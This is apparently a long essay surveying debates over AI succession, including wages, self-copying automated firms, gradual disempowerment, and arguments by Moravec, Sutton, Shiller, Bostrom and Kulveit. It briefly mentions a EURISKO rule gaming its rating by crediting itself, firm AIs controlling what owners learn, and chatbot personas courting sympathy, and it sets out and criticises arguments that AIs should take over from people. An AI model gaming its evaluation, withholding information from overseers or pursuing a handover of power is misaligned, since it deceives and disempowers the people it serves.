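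Payment also helps because it is hard to fake. EURISKO, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, improved its own rules of thumb by rating how interesting they were and giving more computing time to the highest-rated. One rule reached the top rating merely by listing itself as a creator of the other successful rules. If the rules had paid each other from a fixed supply of money, a rule that contributed nothing would have gone broke.

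Failure also has different results in a market than in nature. A starving wolf dies, but a bankrupt firm's buildings, machines and staff usually go to other firms. Firms are selected largely by customers, who, unlike drought or cold, can change their minds about what they want or refuse to buy from a firm whose conduct they dislike.

These protections have limits that matter for succession. The ban on theft protects what people already own, and voluntary trade helps those with something to offer, but nobody has to trade. People can still be outbid for things they need but do not own, such as a rented flat. In Moravec's free marketplace, people cannot afford to eat even though the robot firms steal nothing.

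Miller and Drexler were also designing markets for programs, which, they noted, do not suffer as people do when they go broke. They thought human markets evolve clumsily because a good business idea cannot own anything. The money goes to the person who has the idea, who may forget it, explain it badly or retire. In what they called a direct market, a successful program would keep its earnings, buy more computing time and copy itself with small variations. They admitted that this would be closer to "social darwinism" than the evolution of human societies has been, but saw that as an advantage for software. People who had to earn a living in such a market, however, would be competing with programs that spend their profits directly on copying themselves.

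### Firms that can copy themselves

The essayist Gwern Branwen asks in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* why the best-run company of fifty years ago has not filled every industry with its descendants. He answers that companies vary and undergo selection but cannot replicate. A new division may have nothing of what made its parent good, because the parent's skill was in particular people and how they worked together.

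Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, reached the same conclusion from Price's equation in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*. He argued that selection builds something complicated only if its gains accumulate, which requires offspring to closely resemble their parents. Incompetent companies go bust, so the ones people see tend to be competent, but that alone does not make later companies better. Similarly, long-burning stars are easier to find in the sky than stars that explode young, but later stars do not last longer as a result.

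How much selection can improve firms depends on how faithfully new firms copy their parents. Suppose that selection adds one point to some trait in each generation, and that every new firm keeps only half of its parent's advantage over an ordinary firm. The advantage passed on will approach one point but never exceed it. If new firms keep 99%, the limit is 99 points. DNA is copied far more accurately still, with about one error per hundred million letters in each generation. Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence designs nearly everything complicated about a company, and that bankruptcy then adds only a little information about which designs work.

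In January 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked what would happen if that obstacle disappeared. His *What fully automated firms will look like*, written with help from the researchers Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, describes companies in which AIs as capable as people do every job, including management. Such a company could copy its best engineer a million times, or copy a whole team that worked well together. Copies of the chief executive could replace all the middle managers, and the central AI could absorb what each copy learned. A successful company could found others like itself. Patel compared the change to the appearance of complex cells, after bacteria had stayed simple for billions of years. He gave himself a 25% chance of being roughly right.

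Companies like these would meet all of Lewontin's conditions, with inheritance nearly as faithful as DNA's. They might still not evolve as organisms do, because a company that can copy its staff has little reason to create a competitor. Ronald Coase, the British economist, explained firms as a way to avoid the cost of arranging every transaction in the market. If copies of one AI can coordinate at almost no cost, the firm can keep growing, and if only one firm were left, there would be no selection between firms. Patel doubted that things would go so far. He followed Branwen in thinking that a planner who never risks bankruptcy will drift away from what customers want. In *Looking back from 2041*, an imagined history on the Effective Altruism Forum, the biggest companies pull ahead because they hold the most data on which management practices work, until regulators step in.

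Perfect copying can also leave selection with too little variety. If every company runs the same few models, the companies will differ less from each other, and the covariance in Price's equation will shrink. Several readers raised related problems in replies to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site. One pointed out that a mistake in one copy would be in all of them, as when a single disease destroys a field of identical plants. Companies could keep varied copies on purpose, but in years without trouble they would be paying for variety that brought them no benefit.

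Another reader objected that copies are cheap to make but expensive to run. The reader estimated that all the AI computing clusters in the United States could run only tens of millions of AI workers around the clock. A company with a fixed budget would often do better to give it all to one agent than to split it between two that have to talk to each other. Someone else replied that there would eventually be enough computing power for billions. Both may be right, but about different times. In either case, companies that can copy their staff freely will compete for chips and electricity instead of talent, and people will need some of that electricity.

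Patel's critics also asked who would be in charge. One saw no reason why the human chief executive would stay at the top once the AIs surpassed him. Patel had partly conceded this, because shareholders would know no more than they do today, while the AIs running the company would know almost everything about it. Property law would still entitle the owners to the profits, but they would depend on the AIs to report them.

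Readers asked most insistently where demand would come from. Patel expected the market to keep testing companies by their profits, which come from customers. As in Moravec's robot economy, human wants will decide which companies grow, however fast the companies copy themselves, but only while people are the main customers. To remain customers, people need money, which most of them get from wages.

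## Whether people could live where machines do everything better

Most people live on what their work earns. Butler expected them to keep supporting themselves by feeding and repairing the machines. Moravec expected them to retire on the profits of robot firms, collected through shares or taxes. Either arrangement would let people survive after machines had surpassed them, but Butler's could fail if the machines no longer needed human labor, and Moravec's could fail if people could no longer collect the profits.

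### What a person could still sell

Economists often answer the fear that machines will leave people with nothing to do by citing comparative advantage, the principle that a less productive party still gains from trade by doing what it is least bad at. David Ricardo explained it in 1817 with the example of England and Portugal trading cloth and wine. The same reasoning applies to a person and a robot that is better at everything:

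| | Units of A per hour | Units of B per hour | Units of A given up for each B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |

If the person spends an hour making B instead of A, the economy loses one A and gains half a B. The robot can then make half a B less, which frees three minutes, enough to make five A. The economy ends up with the same amount of B and four more A. Somebody can therefore profit by hiring the person, however good the robot is.

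Comparative advantage means that trade continues, but it doesn't guarantee a wage the person can live on. An hour of the person's work saves three minutes of robot time, so no employer will pay more for it than those three minutes cost. If a robot rents for $2 an hour, the person can earn 10 cents an hour, or 80 cents in an eight-hour day, which is below the World Bank's extreme poverty line of $3 a day. If robots are scarce and rent for $100 an hour, the person earns $5 an hour, or $40 a day. Someone who needs $10 a day to stay alive can live on this work only if robots rent for at least $25 an hour.

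Even this trade depends on being easy to arrange. If the robot must spend more than three minutes explaining and checking each hour of the person's work, hiring the person wastes its time. In their podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin discuss the hopeful view that an advanced AI would trade with people much as people might trade with ants, because its time would always have other uses. People don't trade with ants, partly because nobody can explain a job to one. This obstacle would be smaller for AI systems, which understand human language, but a slow or unreliable worker may still not be worth hiring.

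### Horses and people

Horses show that an animal's work can become worth less than its keep. The number of horses in the United States rose from 4.3 million in 1840 to 27.3 million in 1920, even though railways had replaced stagecoaches and the telegraph had replaced the Pony Express. Then cars and tractors spread, and by 1960 only about three million horses and mules remained on farms. A horse could still pull a cart, and there must have been some task at which it was least bad. But an additional horse "was not worth its feed and care", according to an article published by the World Economic Forum (2015), so owners had no reason to keep up their numbers.

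The Nobel-winning economist Wassily Leontief made the comparison between people and horses famous. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment*, Leontief (1983) predicted that people's role in production would shrink as the role of horses in farming had shrunk before tractors replaced them all. He thought earlier experience with machines was a poor guide because older machines had replaced muscle and computers were taking over the work of the nervous system (quoted in Conversable Economist, 2016).

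Leontief also warned against taking comfort from high productivity. In *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?* (1979), he pointed out that the harvest per horse rose steadily while tractors were replacing horses, because the harvest was divided among fewer and fewer horses. Likewise, telephone companies once needed several thousand operators to connect a million long-distance calls and by 1979 needed a few dozen. He wrote that calls per operator would become infinite when the last operator lost the job.

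However, he added that "human beings are not horses", since they can reason and vote. He wanted governments to shorten the working week and make up the lost income. Unemployment in the United States passed 10% in 1982, which seemed to confirm his worries, but *Learning (more) from horse employment history* recounts that its long rise ended there.

The economist Brian Albrecht gives a reason for this in *You are not a horse* (Economic Forces, 2026). When a machine makes something cheaper, buyers spend the money they save on other things, which may need human work. In 1929 Americans spent most of their money on physical goods. Today about two-thirds goes to services such as health care and restaurants, which pay a larger share of their income to workers. Horses, by contrast, could do only a few jobs and had no growing industry to move to. Albrecht also cites research that attributes over 75%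 of this kind of shift to rising incomes and the rest to changing prices, which suggests that people want more human service as they get richer.

He offers a rough lower bound. If AI took over 85% of the economy completely, and workers received 30% of what people spent on the rest, such as care of the elderly, live performance and skilled trades, labour's share of all income would be 0.15 × 0.30, or 4.5%. If the economy were about 13 times its present size, that share would be worth as much as a 60% share today.

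The bound is only as reliable as the 15% and 30% figures, which Albrecht chose for illustration. He describes an argument by the economist Philip Trammell that both would shrink. Coca-Cola's share of the American soft drink market fell from half to below 20% as Diet Coke, energy drinks and other varieties multiplied, although many people still liked the original. AI could likewise keep inventing things that compete with human service. The calculation also assumes that people do the spending. A wealthy person may prefer a human waiter, but a robot firm that spends its income on land and chips has no use for one.

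### Wages in two models

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, worked out what would happen to wages if computers could both help workers and replace them. In his simplest model, output is

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

where A is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers and K is all other capital, such as factories and roads. The exponents measure how much each input contributes. Labour is the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to do the same work, and competition sets the wage at αY/L, a fixed fraction of output per worker.

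As long as intelligent machines are too expensive to build, all the workers are human, and wages rise with output per person. Once the machines are cheap enough, investors build more of them until an additional machine earns only enough to cover its cost. A person doing the same job can't earn more than the machine, so wages fall as fast as computers get cheaper. With figures he considered conservative, Hanson calculated that the economy would double every 18 months instead of every 16 years, while wages halved every two years.

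Suppose someone earns $100 a day from work and $1 a day from shares when this begins. After ten years, the work pays about $3 a day, and the shares pay about $100 if the person has kept the same fraction of the economy's capital. People who own nothing have only the $3, which might not cover their food. Hanson noted one exception, that wages keep rising with the economy if owners of capital value services that only people can provide.

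The Yale economist Pascual Restrepo, who discloses that he sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, reached a more cheerful conclusion about wages in *We Won't be Missed* (2025). He assumed that computers could do every kind of work, given enough computing power, and that computing power would grow without limit. He distinguished "bottleneck" work, such as producing food and energy, which has to grow for the economy to grow, from "supplementary" work, such as the arts and hospitality, which doesn't.

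Restrepo explained why comparative advantage wouldn't reserve some of the bottleneck work for people. If only people grew food while computers made everything else, the economy would soon have far more of everything else than it could use, and food would become extremely valuable. Moving some computing power into farming would then be worthwhile. People could still farm, but they would earn only the value of the computing power they saved. For example, if a computer can do an hour of an accountant's work for $20, the accountant can't charge more than $20 for it.

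This limit could be high for a while. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that the world's computers together perform about 10²¹, so the computers would match only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. (By Moravec's 1993 estimate of ten trillion operations a second for a brain, they would match a hundred million.) On Restrepo's figures, computing power would be scarce, like the robots that rent for $100 an hour. But as computing power grew, the economy would grow with it while human work stayed the same, so labour's share of income would approach zero.

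Restrepo nevertheless proved that total wages in his model never fall below their level before AI. If a representative group of workers moved to a zone without AI and worked as people did before, they would produce as much as they used to earn. If they were earning less than that outside the zone, the move would increase the economy's total output, and a competitive economy would already have made any such improvement. So workers as a group can't earn less than before, although those whose skills computers can suddenly copy may lose a great deal.

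The two models disagree mainly because they assume different limits on production. In Hanson's, doubling every input less than doubles output, as would happen if land were fixed. In Restrepo's, computing power and human skill are the only scarce resources. He acknowledges that his proof fails if production needs another scarce resource, because the zone without AI would have to bid for it against the rest of the economy.

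Land is one example. Farmers in the United States pay an average of about $160 a year to rent an acre of cropland, and solar companies often offer several times that. Solar panels still cover only a small fraction of farmland, partly because people want a limited amount of electricity. If machines could turn any amount of electricity into profit, that limit would disappear, and farming would compete with computing for every sunny field. In Moravec's scenario, robot firms price people out in this way.

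Restrepo replies that AI would also help expand the supply of land and energy, and that wages and rents together would still rise, since people own the land as well as their labour. But that is true only of people as a whole, and a tenant who owns no land would earn lower wages and pay higher rent. A government could protect tenants by giving everybody a plot, or a fixed amount of energy, that they could not sell. Without the ban, many would probably sell to a robot firm at a high price and later run out of money.

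### What AI has done to work so far

For more than a century, around 60% of US output has gone to paying workers, according to *Gradual Disempowerment*, so a large and lasting fall in that share would be a sign that machines were replacing people. The clearest effects of AI so far are on single tasks. In *You are not a horse*, Albrecht cites studies in which AI helped customer-support staff resolve about 15% more problems an hour, cut the time professional writing took by 40%, and let programmers finish a coding task 55.8% faster.

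Faster work does not always mean fewer workers. If a support centre handles the same number of problems, a 15% gain in productivity lets it cut staff hours by about 13%. If lower prices bring in 15% more problems, it needs as many hours as before. Albrecht cites the economist Bessen, who found both outcomes at different stages of the same industries. Power looms reduced the labour needed for each yard of cloth, but cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and textile employment rose for decades. Eventually buyers had about as much cloth as they wanted, and further automation reduced employment.

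Forecasts of how AI will affect jobs vary widely. Albrecht quotes Elon Musk's prediction that AI will replace all jobs, and mentions OpenAI investors who talk of 80% by 2030. *Humans could go the way of horses* (Edwards, 2026) reports that analysts at the bank Goldman Sachs estimated in January 2026 how many jobs AI would destroy and were pleasantly surprised. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment will grow by 5.2 million between 2024 and 2034, and the number of software developers by 17.9%, although AI can already do much of their work. Albrecht concedes that this projection could be completely wrong.

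Even if labour's share of income fell, total pay could still rise. If the share fell from 60% to 59% in a year when the economy grew by 3%, total pay would rise by about 1.3%. Albrecht suspects that the United States may be in this situation now. Rising pay doesn't rule out a later collapse, though, because in Hanson's model wages rise for a long time before they fall.

### A small share of a very large output

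If wages collapsed, people could still live well on a small part of what machines produced. Paying each of the world's 8.2 billion people $10 a day would cost about $30 trillion a year, about a quarter of the world's output in 2025. If output grew a hundredfold and the prices of necessities stayed the same, it would cost about a quarter of 1% of output, and paying everybody $100 a day would cost 2.6%. Moravec's pension is therefore affordable in any economy that grows as much as he expected, unless the price of land and energy rises with it.

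Ownership alone would not give most people such an income. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, quote the economist Thomas Piketty's finding that the poorer half of every known society has owned virtually nothing, generally little more than 5% of total wealth. They propose sharing the machines' income more widely, and offer Alaska as a model. Since 1976 the state has put part of its oil revenue into a fund, which pays a yearly dividend to nearly every resident. In 2014 each received $1,884, or a little over $5 a day.

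Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that people need not share the fate of horses because people, unlike horses, can own capital, vote and revolt. They point to Alaskans' two-to-one vote for the state's oil fund, which pays residents a dividend. But the dividend depends on politics. When oil revenue fell in 2016, the governor cut the payment roughly in half, and the state's supreme court allowed it. In 2025 the dividend was $1,000.

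### Whether people would keep the power to claim it

Jan Kulveit and five colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people's political power depends on their being useful. Governments need citizens to pay taxes, run offices and serve as soldiers and police. The paper cites the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that this dependence pushed states to become more responsive, and it explains mass schooling similarly, as a way for states to get capable workers and soldiers. Even a dictator has to worry that police and soldiers will refuse orders. If machines did the work and the policing and generated the tax revenue, rulers would lose much of their reason to listen to citizens.

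People could still vote themselves a pension, but Kulveit and colleagues think this would not solve the problem, because depending on the government for their income would give it more power over them and leave them with less power over it. Revolt would also be harder against a state that could detect unrest early and send machines to stop it. In what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people might remain rich but lose their say over the economy and the state. In absolute disempowerment, people could not meet even their basic needs, because AI had outbid them for land and energy or because firms had stopped maintaining the supply chains that feed them.

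Kulveit and colleagues' best evidence comes from "rentier states", which live on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens' taxes. Moravec admired Kuwait, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates for sharing their oil wealth so widely, but the same countries also show what worries them. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens kept their free schooling and health care but lost much of their control over these benefits.

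Norway shows that oil money need not destroy a democracy that existed before the money arrived. It was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and its parliament still controls the fund that holds the proceeds. But Norway also continued to need its workers and taxpayers, as every country has so far, so it tests only part of the argument.

Pensioners are another partial counterexample, because they no longer work but are still among the best-protected groups in most democracies. They vote in large numbers, and younger voters, who have parents and expect to grow old, sympathize with them. But that sympathy comes from people who work. In Moravec's economy the only workers would be machines, which would have no vote and whose goodwill would depend on the laws people had built into them.

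*Why do we need social singularity?* objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment all assume that AI will go on improving without interruption. If progress stopped while people were still needed for some essential work, they would keep their bargaining power. But progress would stop only by decision or by accident, and the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe discourages any one company or country from choosing to stop.

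Kulveit and colleagues concede that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing disempowerment. They suggest starting by measuring it, for example by recording AI's share of national income separately from the shares of labour and capital, and by tracking how many major corporate decisions AI systems make. Voters could use such figures to spot the danger while their work still gave them influence. Alaska and Norway secured public claims on their oil while their governments still depended on their citizens, and a public claim on the output of machines would probably be easiest to win under the same condition.

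## Who welcomed succession and who warned against it, 1988 to 2026

Hans Moravec and Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, both expected computers to match the brain by about 2030 or 2040, and both thought that the robots that followed might leave no room for people. Moravec was delighted by the prospect, while Joy was so troubled that he could imagine having to give up his profession. Later writers have continued to argue about whether the new machines would be conscious, whether they would keep human values, and whether the inevitability of succession would be a reason to welcome it.

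### Children of our minds

Moravec welcomed succession mainly because he saw intelligent machines as the children of human minds, hence the title of his 1988 book, *Mind Children*. The Futurist quoted his view that they would "learn our skills, and share our goals and values". When Platt described succession by robots as humanity's demise, Moravec answered that it would no more mean extinction than a new generation of children does. He added that a meteor, a disease or a change in the climate would sooner or later kill off biological people, and that robots might survive it. He also asked whether anyone really wanted "more millennia of the same old human soap opera".

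The comparison with children is incomplete, since parents die of age and illness, not because their children have outbid them for land and energy. Moravec's own forecast also undermines the claim about shared values, because he expected the robot companies in space to keep rewriting themselves until little of their human law remained.

Platt asked about people who did not want any of this. Moravec said nobody would force them, since they could choose whether to buy a household robot. But he also said that progress is "inflicted on people" as evolution is, and that people like him had as much influence on it as mosquitoes pushing a rolling boulder. Both can be true, because a person who refuses to buy a robot still has to live in an economy full of them.

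Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, called *Mind Children* as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, according to Platt. Weizenbaum had left Nazi Germany as a boy, so he probably did not make the comparison lightly. The comparison is unfair to Moravec, who wanted a comfortable pension for everybody, but it makes more sense as a warning about how others might use the idea that superior beings should replace inferior ones. In *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), Weizenbaum had argued that people should keep making some decisions, such as a judge's, even if computers could make them, because computers do not share human experience.

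Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality, rejected the belief that people are nothing more than patterns of information, which he called "cybernetic totalism" in *One Half a Manifesto* (2000). This belief can make replacing people with machines look harmless, because a machine could carry on the same pattern or a better one. Lanier held that experience is real and not a side effect of the pattern. He also argued, in *You Are Not a Gadget* (2010), that a machine may seem intelligent only because people have lowered their standards. That suspicion looks weaker now that machines prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians, but his point about experience does not depend on how intelligent machines are.

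### Joy's alarm

Joy's worry began in the autumn of 1998, when the inventor Ray Kurzweil gave him part of a forthcoming book. It quoted a passage predicting that people would let machines make more and more decisions until switching them off "would amount to suicide". Joy then found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. He thought Kaczynski criminally insane but could not dismiss the argument. Joy saw support for it in Moravec's *Robot* and in George Dyson's suspicion that nature is on the side of the machines. Moravec and Dyson had not meant to raise an alarm, but Joy cited both as evidence that people might not survive.

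Joy feared self-replication most because, he wrote, one robot can become many, whereas a bomb explodes only once. He thought the step from an intelligent robot to a robot species would be small, but this underestimates the mines, factories and power stations that a robot would need to copy itself. He also denied that robots would be humanity's children "in any sense that we understand", and expected that people who moved their minds into machines would probably lose their humanity by doing so.

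Joy's friend Danny Hillis, a computer designer, told him that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Moravec gave Platt the same answer. This is probably true, but people have got used to many bad things, so it doesn't show that the changes would be good.

Joy proposed giving up research that was too dangerous. His precedent was the American decision to abandon biological weapons, followed by treaties against biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993. But the Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty and secretly went on making biological weapons on a large scale, which weakens the precedent. Joy himself saw another difficulty. Robots, unlike germ weapons, have commercial uses, so inspectors would have to look inside ordinary companies.

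### Sutton's four steps

Later welcomers included Larry Page, a co-founder of Google. In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark recounted an argument between Page and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. In the passage that Hendrycks quotes, Tegmark describes Page's view as "digital utopianism", which holds that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution, and that the outcome is almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free. By Tegmark's account, Page called Musk a "specieist" for favouring carbon over silicon. Musk kept asking why Page was so sure that digital life would not destroy everything people care about, but Tegmark's summary does not include an answer.

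Hendrycks quotes Jürgen Schmidhuber, a German computer scientist known for his work on neural networks, as saying that humans will not remain "the crown of creation", but that this is all right because they are a tiny part of a scheme leading the universe towards greater complexity.

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from reward, has given the fullest argument. In a 2025 interview with Patel, he set out four steps:

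1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single point of view that prevails, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence but will go on to superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton concluded from a four-step argument that succession "to digital intelligence or augmented humans" is inevitable, and Patel agreed. That conclusion is justified only if every step is nearly certain. If each step independently had a 90% chance of being right, the chance that all four were right would be only about 66%.

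The fourth step is the most doubtful, because the cleverest people are seldom the most powerful, and a machine's owner may keep the power it brings. At a discussion in Toronto in 2023, Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas objected to the fear behind this step, saying that history has virtually no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones, according to Rifat in *What is the future of AI alignment?*. The dodo and the great auk are counterexamples unless he meant only deliberate extermination, and succession does not require anyone to intend it. Sutton's conclusion also covers successors who are people improved by their own use of AI, in which case humanity would have changed without being replaced by anyone else.

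Sutton gave separate reasons for welcoming the change. He argued that building a mind would be a triumph because people have tried to understand their own for thousands of years. He also divided the history of the universe into four stages, marked by the appearance of stars, planets, life and finally designed beings. In his account, parents can make intelligent children without knowing how intelligence works, but engineers could understand a designed mind and therefore alter it at will. Today's AI doesn't fit that description, because companies train it without fully understanding the result.

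Sutton told Patel that people can choose whether to regard AIs as their offspring and be proud, or as strangers and be horrified. The label people chose would not change what the AIs did. Patel replied that kinship is not enough, since the Nazis were human too and nobody would happily hand power to a future generation of them. Sutton said he thought the current situation was "pretty bad", which made him open to change. Patel answered that a Russian in the 1900s could have said the same under the tsar and should still have asked what would replace the tsar.

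Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by teaching them to be honest and to refuse to do harm, without planning their whole lives. Sutton doubted that people share any universal values to teach. In Toronto he had called it arrogant to assume that human goals are the best ones, and wrong to treat powerful AIs as slaves, though he did not want to give every system its freedom, self-driving cars for example. He did suggest that change should be voluntary, which is hard to reconcile with his four steps, since people cannot refuse something inevitable.

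### A duty to be replaced

The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argued that people should bring about their own replacement, whether or not it would happen anyway. He assumed that people will be able to make artificial minds with every feature that matters morally, including consciousness and the capacity for love. He also assumed that they will be able to leave out human failings such as cruelty, hopeless desires and decay in old age fairly easily.

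Shiller next considered future generations. Most people think it wrong to make themselves slightly richer by wrecking the climate for those who come later. It stays wrong even though such policies change which people meet and have children, so that the victims would otherwise never have existed. The wrong must therefore be that the future contains worse lives than it could have, rather than that particular people end up worse off than they would have been. If that is a reason not to lower future well-being, he argued, there is an equally good reason to raise it when this requires only a small sacrifice from the living.

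Shiller argued that land, energy and materials are limited, and that the resources that keep a human alive might instead support artificial beings with better lives. Once that is possible, he concluded, people should "engineer the extinction of the human race" to make room for them. He ruled out force and suicide, thought nobody should lose the right to have children, and left open whether replacement would be a strict obligation or only a good and decent thing to do. Humanity could shrink gradually instead. If every couple had one child, a population of today's 8.2 billion would disappear after about 33 generations, or roughly 900 years. Shiller thought the last humans could enjoy the company of their artificial successors.

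Shiller blamed human misery on evolution, which rewarded survival rather than happiness. Companies choose AI models for usefulness, so the models that win this competition are no more likely to be happy than the people evolution produced. His argument therefore supports replacement only by beings designed to live well and protected from competition afterwards, not the succession that Butler and Moravec described, in which buyers and markets choose the successors.

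*Eigenism* (2026) rejects the impartial adding-up of well-being that makes many contented digital minds seem better than fewer human ones. It holds that well-being has moral weight when it is connected to others, so a hundred trillion near-identical AIs would share the credit for what they have in common instead of multiplying it. This blocks the case for mass replacement, but it also seems to make a lonely and unremarkable person count for less. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* takes a milder view that doesn't depend on adding up well-being or require humans to make way. It argues that creating artificial offspring could give human lives more meaning, partly because something like human life would continue after its makers died.

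### Successors who enjoy nothing

Shiller assumed that humanity's successors would be conscious. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked what would happen if competition did not favour consciousness. He was attacking the view that evolution has produced ever more complex and conscious beings and can therefore be trusted to keep doing so. He called this view Panglossian, after the optimist in Voltaire's *Candide*.

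Bostrom pointed out that a long record of progress is poor evidence that it was inevitable. Even if life died out early on 99.9% of the planets where it began, intelligent observers would still live on the others and see a long history of success. He added that even if progress so far had been inevitable, it might not continue.

Bostrom imagined "uploads", human minds copied into computers, competing for work. An upload could hire a specialised module to do arithmetic instead of knowing any itself, then hire others to handle language and make decisions about its own life. Uploads that preferred to do everything themselves would lose to those that hired modules. Eventually the economy might contain structures far more intelligent than any person, but no conscious beings. George Eliot had imagined such a planet in 1879, but Bostrom explained how ordinary business decisions could lead to one.

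In Bostrom's other scenario, the workers are conscious but do nothing except dull, intense labour. Humour, music and friendship helped people's ancestors to survive, but they might not help in an economy of uploads. Bostrom doubted that such pleasures would last as signals, the way a peacock's tail signals health. Beings that reproduce by copying have no mates to impress, and an auditor could check their abilities more easily than a dance could show them. Signals can also be worthless in themselves, as when Kwakiutl chiefs in north-western America competed by destroying their own wealth.

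Leisure also depends on incomes above subsistence, which people have because the economy has grown faster than the population. Uploads could copy themselves in days or less. A population that doubled every day would grow a thousandfold in ten days, faster than any economy could.

Bostrom did not predict either outcome. He did not object to machines as such, since he thought it made no basic moral difference whether a mind runs on neurons or silicon, so Page's charge of speciesism does not apply to him. He and those who welcomed succession disagree about whether the machines would be conscious, which is difficult to settle because there is no accepted test. Moravec told Platt that nobody could prove that a robot was not conscious if it seemed to be and said so. But its consciousness could not be proved either, and wrongly assuming that machines are conscious could leave a world without any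 experience.

### Whether inevitability justifies anything

Hendrycks, who mainly argues that natural selection will favour selfish AIs, accused Page, Schmidhuber and Sutton of "conflating evolution with progress and goodness". Bostrom had made the same point by imagining a plague that kills every mammal. The germs would have proved fitter, but nobody would call the result good. This criticism applies more to Schmidhuber's remark about complexity than to Sutton's argument, which also appealed to the value of understanding and to humanity's bad record.

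Hendrycks added that evolution might be bad for the AIs too. Animals have evolved claws, shells and toxins against each other, which take a lot of resources and often leave no species better off. AIs competing without restraint could get stuck in similar arms races and suffer in them. He argued that even someone who cares only about filling the universe with digital life should be patient, because each year of delay would put at most a few galaxies out of reach, while a mistake could lose everything.

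Page's confidence that free digital minds would turn out well might rest on the hope that cleverer beings are also more moral. Hendrycks replied that this would hold only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and the AIs act on them. An AI that concluded it should maximise pleasure might decide to replace people with minds that produce it more efficiently. Shiller reached a similar conclusion but ruled out the use of force.

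The inevitability of succession would not be enough reason to welcome it. Death is inevitable, but people still have good reason to care when and how they die. Sutton said that succession could turn out well or badly, so even if he is right about the four steps, people still have to decide which kind to work for.

The first step also depends on politics, which can change. Bostrom thought only a "singleton" could steer evolution, meaning a world with one decision-making power at the top, such as a world government, a lasting alliance or even a moral code that enforced itself. A singleton could tax mindless competitors and subsidise conscious ones. A single country that tried this would fall behind the others, just as one of Moravec's tribes would lose its firms if it taxed them too heavily. Bostrom noted that political units have tended to grow over history. Sutton, by contrast, prefers decentralised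 cooperation, and in the abstract of a talk, *The future of AI*, he warned against "centralized control based on fear/safety". His worry has some force, because Bostrom's list of possible singletons includes a world dictatorship, which would have no rival to correct it.

### Why the welcome spreads

In *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (October 2025), Jan Kulveit, who had led the work on gradual disempowerment, examined why people find the arguments for succession attractive. He treated ideas as spreading from mind to mind and surviving if they suit the people who hold them, whether or not they are true. He argued that people who build AI often know the case that it is dangerous, but also want to think of themselves as good. They may grieve at the thought of becoming obsolete, dread a catastrophe, fear being on the wrong side of history, and have learned from two centuries of experience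 that technology makes life better. In his account, believing that AIs are humanity's worthy heirs relieves all of these tensions.

Kulveit thought that such a belief could be built from existing ideas, including contempt for human cruelty, the campaign against speciesism, the picture of AIs as children, and stories about the direction of history. AI systems could spread it too, since some chatbot personas gain users' sympathy by claiming to be conscious.

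His theory predicts that the belief will be strongest close to the companies building AI, and some reports from late 2026 fit that prediction. Ruxandra Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a benevolent AI to rule people permanently. He did not prefer this but thought it better than everyone dying. Connor Williams's *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026) cites Teslo's estimate that 30–40% of the AI safety community supports handing over control, and says the idea is very unpopular with the public. But the same pattern would appear if people who already liked the idea were more likely to go into AI work. Williams also reports that Amodei, who runs Anthropic, denied that he or the company supports a handover. Williams does not believe him, partly because of what other Anthropic leaders have said.

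Those who welcome succession mean different things by it. A permanent handover could leave people alive and comfortable. David Shapiro (2026) writes in *AI is not your tool or slave. It is your successor* that the writer Daniel Faggella believes in a moral duty to create a superior species and then step aside. Émile Torres (2026) objects in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading* that the usual label obscures a larger group, who want the successors to be transformed versions of themselves. Musk is hard to place. In October 2026 he wrote that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Torres reports that many readers took Musk's remark to mean that machines should replace people, although Musk had taken the opposite side in an argument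 with Page.

Explaining why a belief spreads does not show that it is false, and fear of AI presumably spreads for psychological reasons too. Kulveit addressed whether successionism is true only briefly, at the end of his essay, where he called it false and dangerous. He allowed that a future humanity might choose to hand over to machines, but thought that people were still far from the limits of their own wisdom and should become wiser before making an irreversible decision. He also objected that most people want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would in practice require force or trickery. Shiller's version avoids that objection only if people around the world freely choose to have fewer children over many generations.

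## The 2023 argument that natural selection favours AIs, and what it took from older visions

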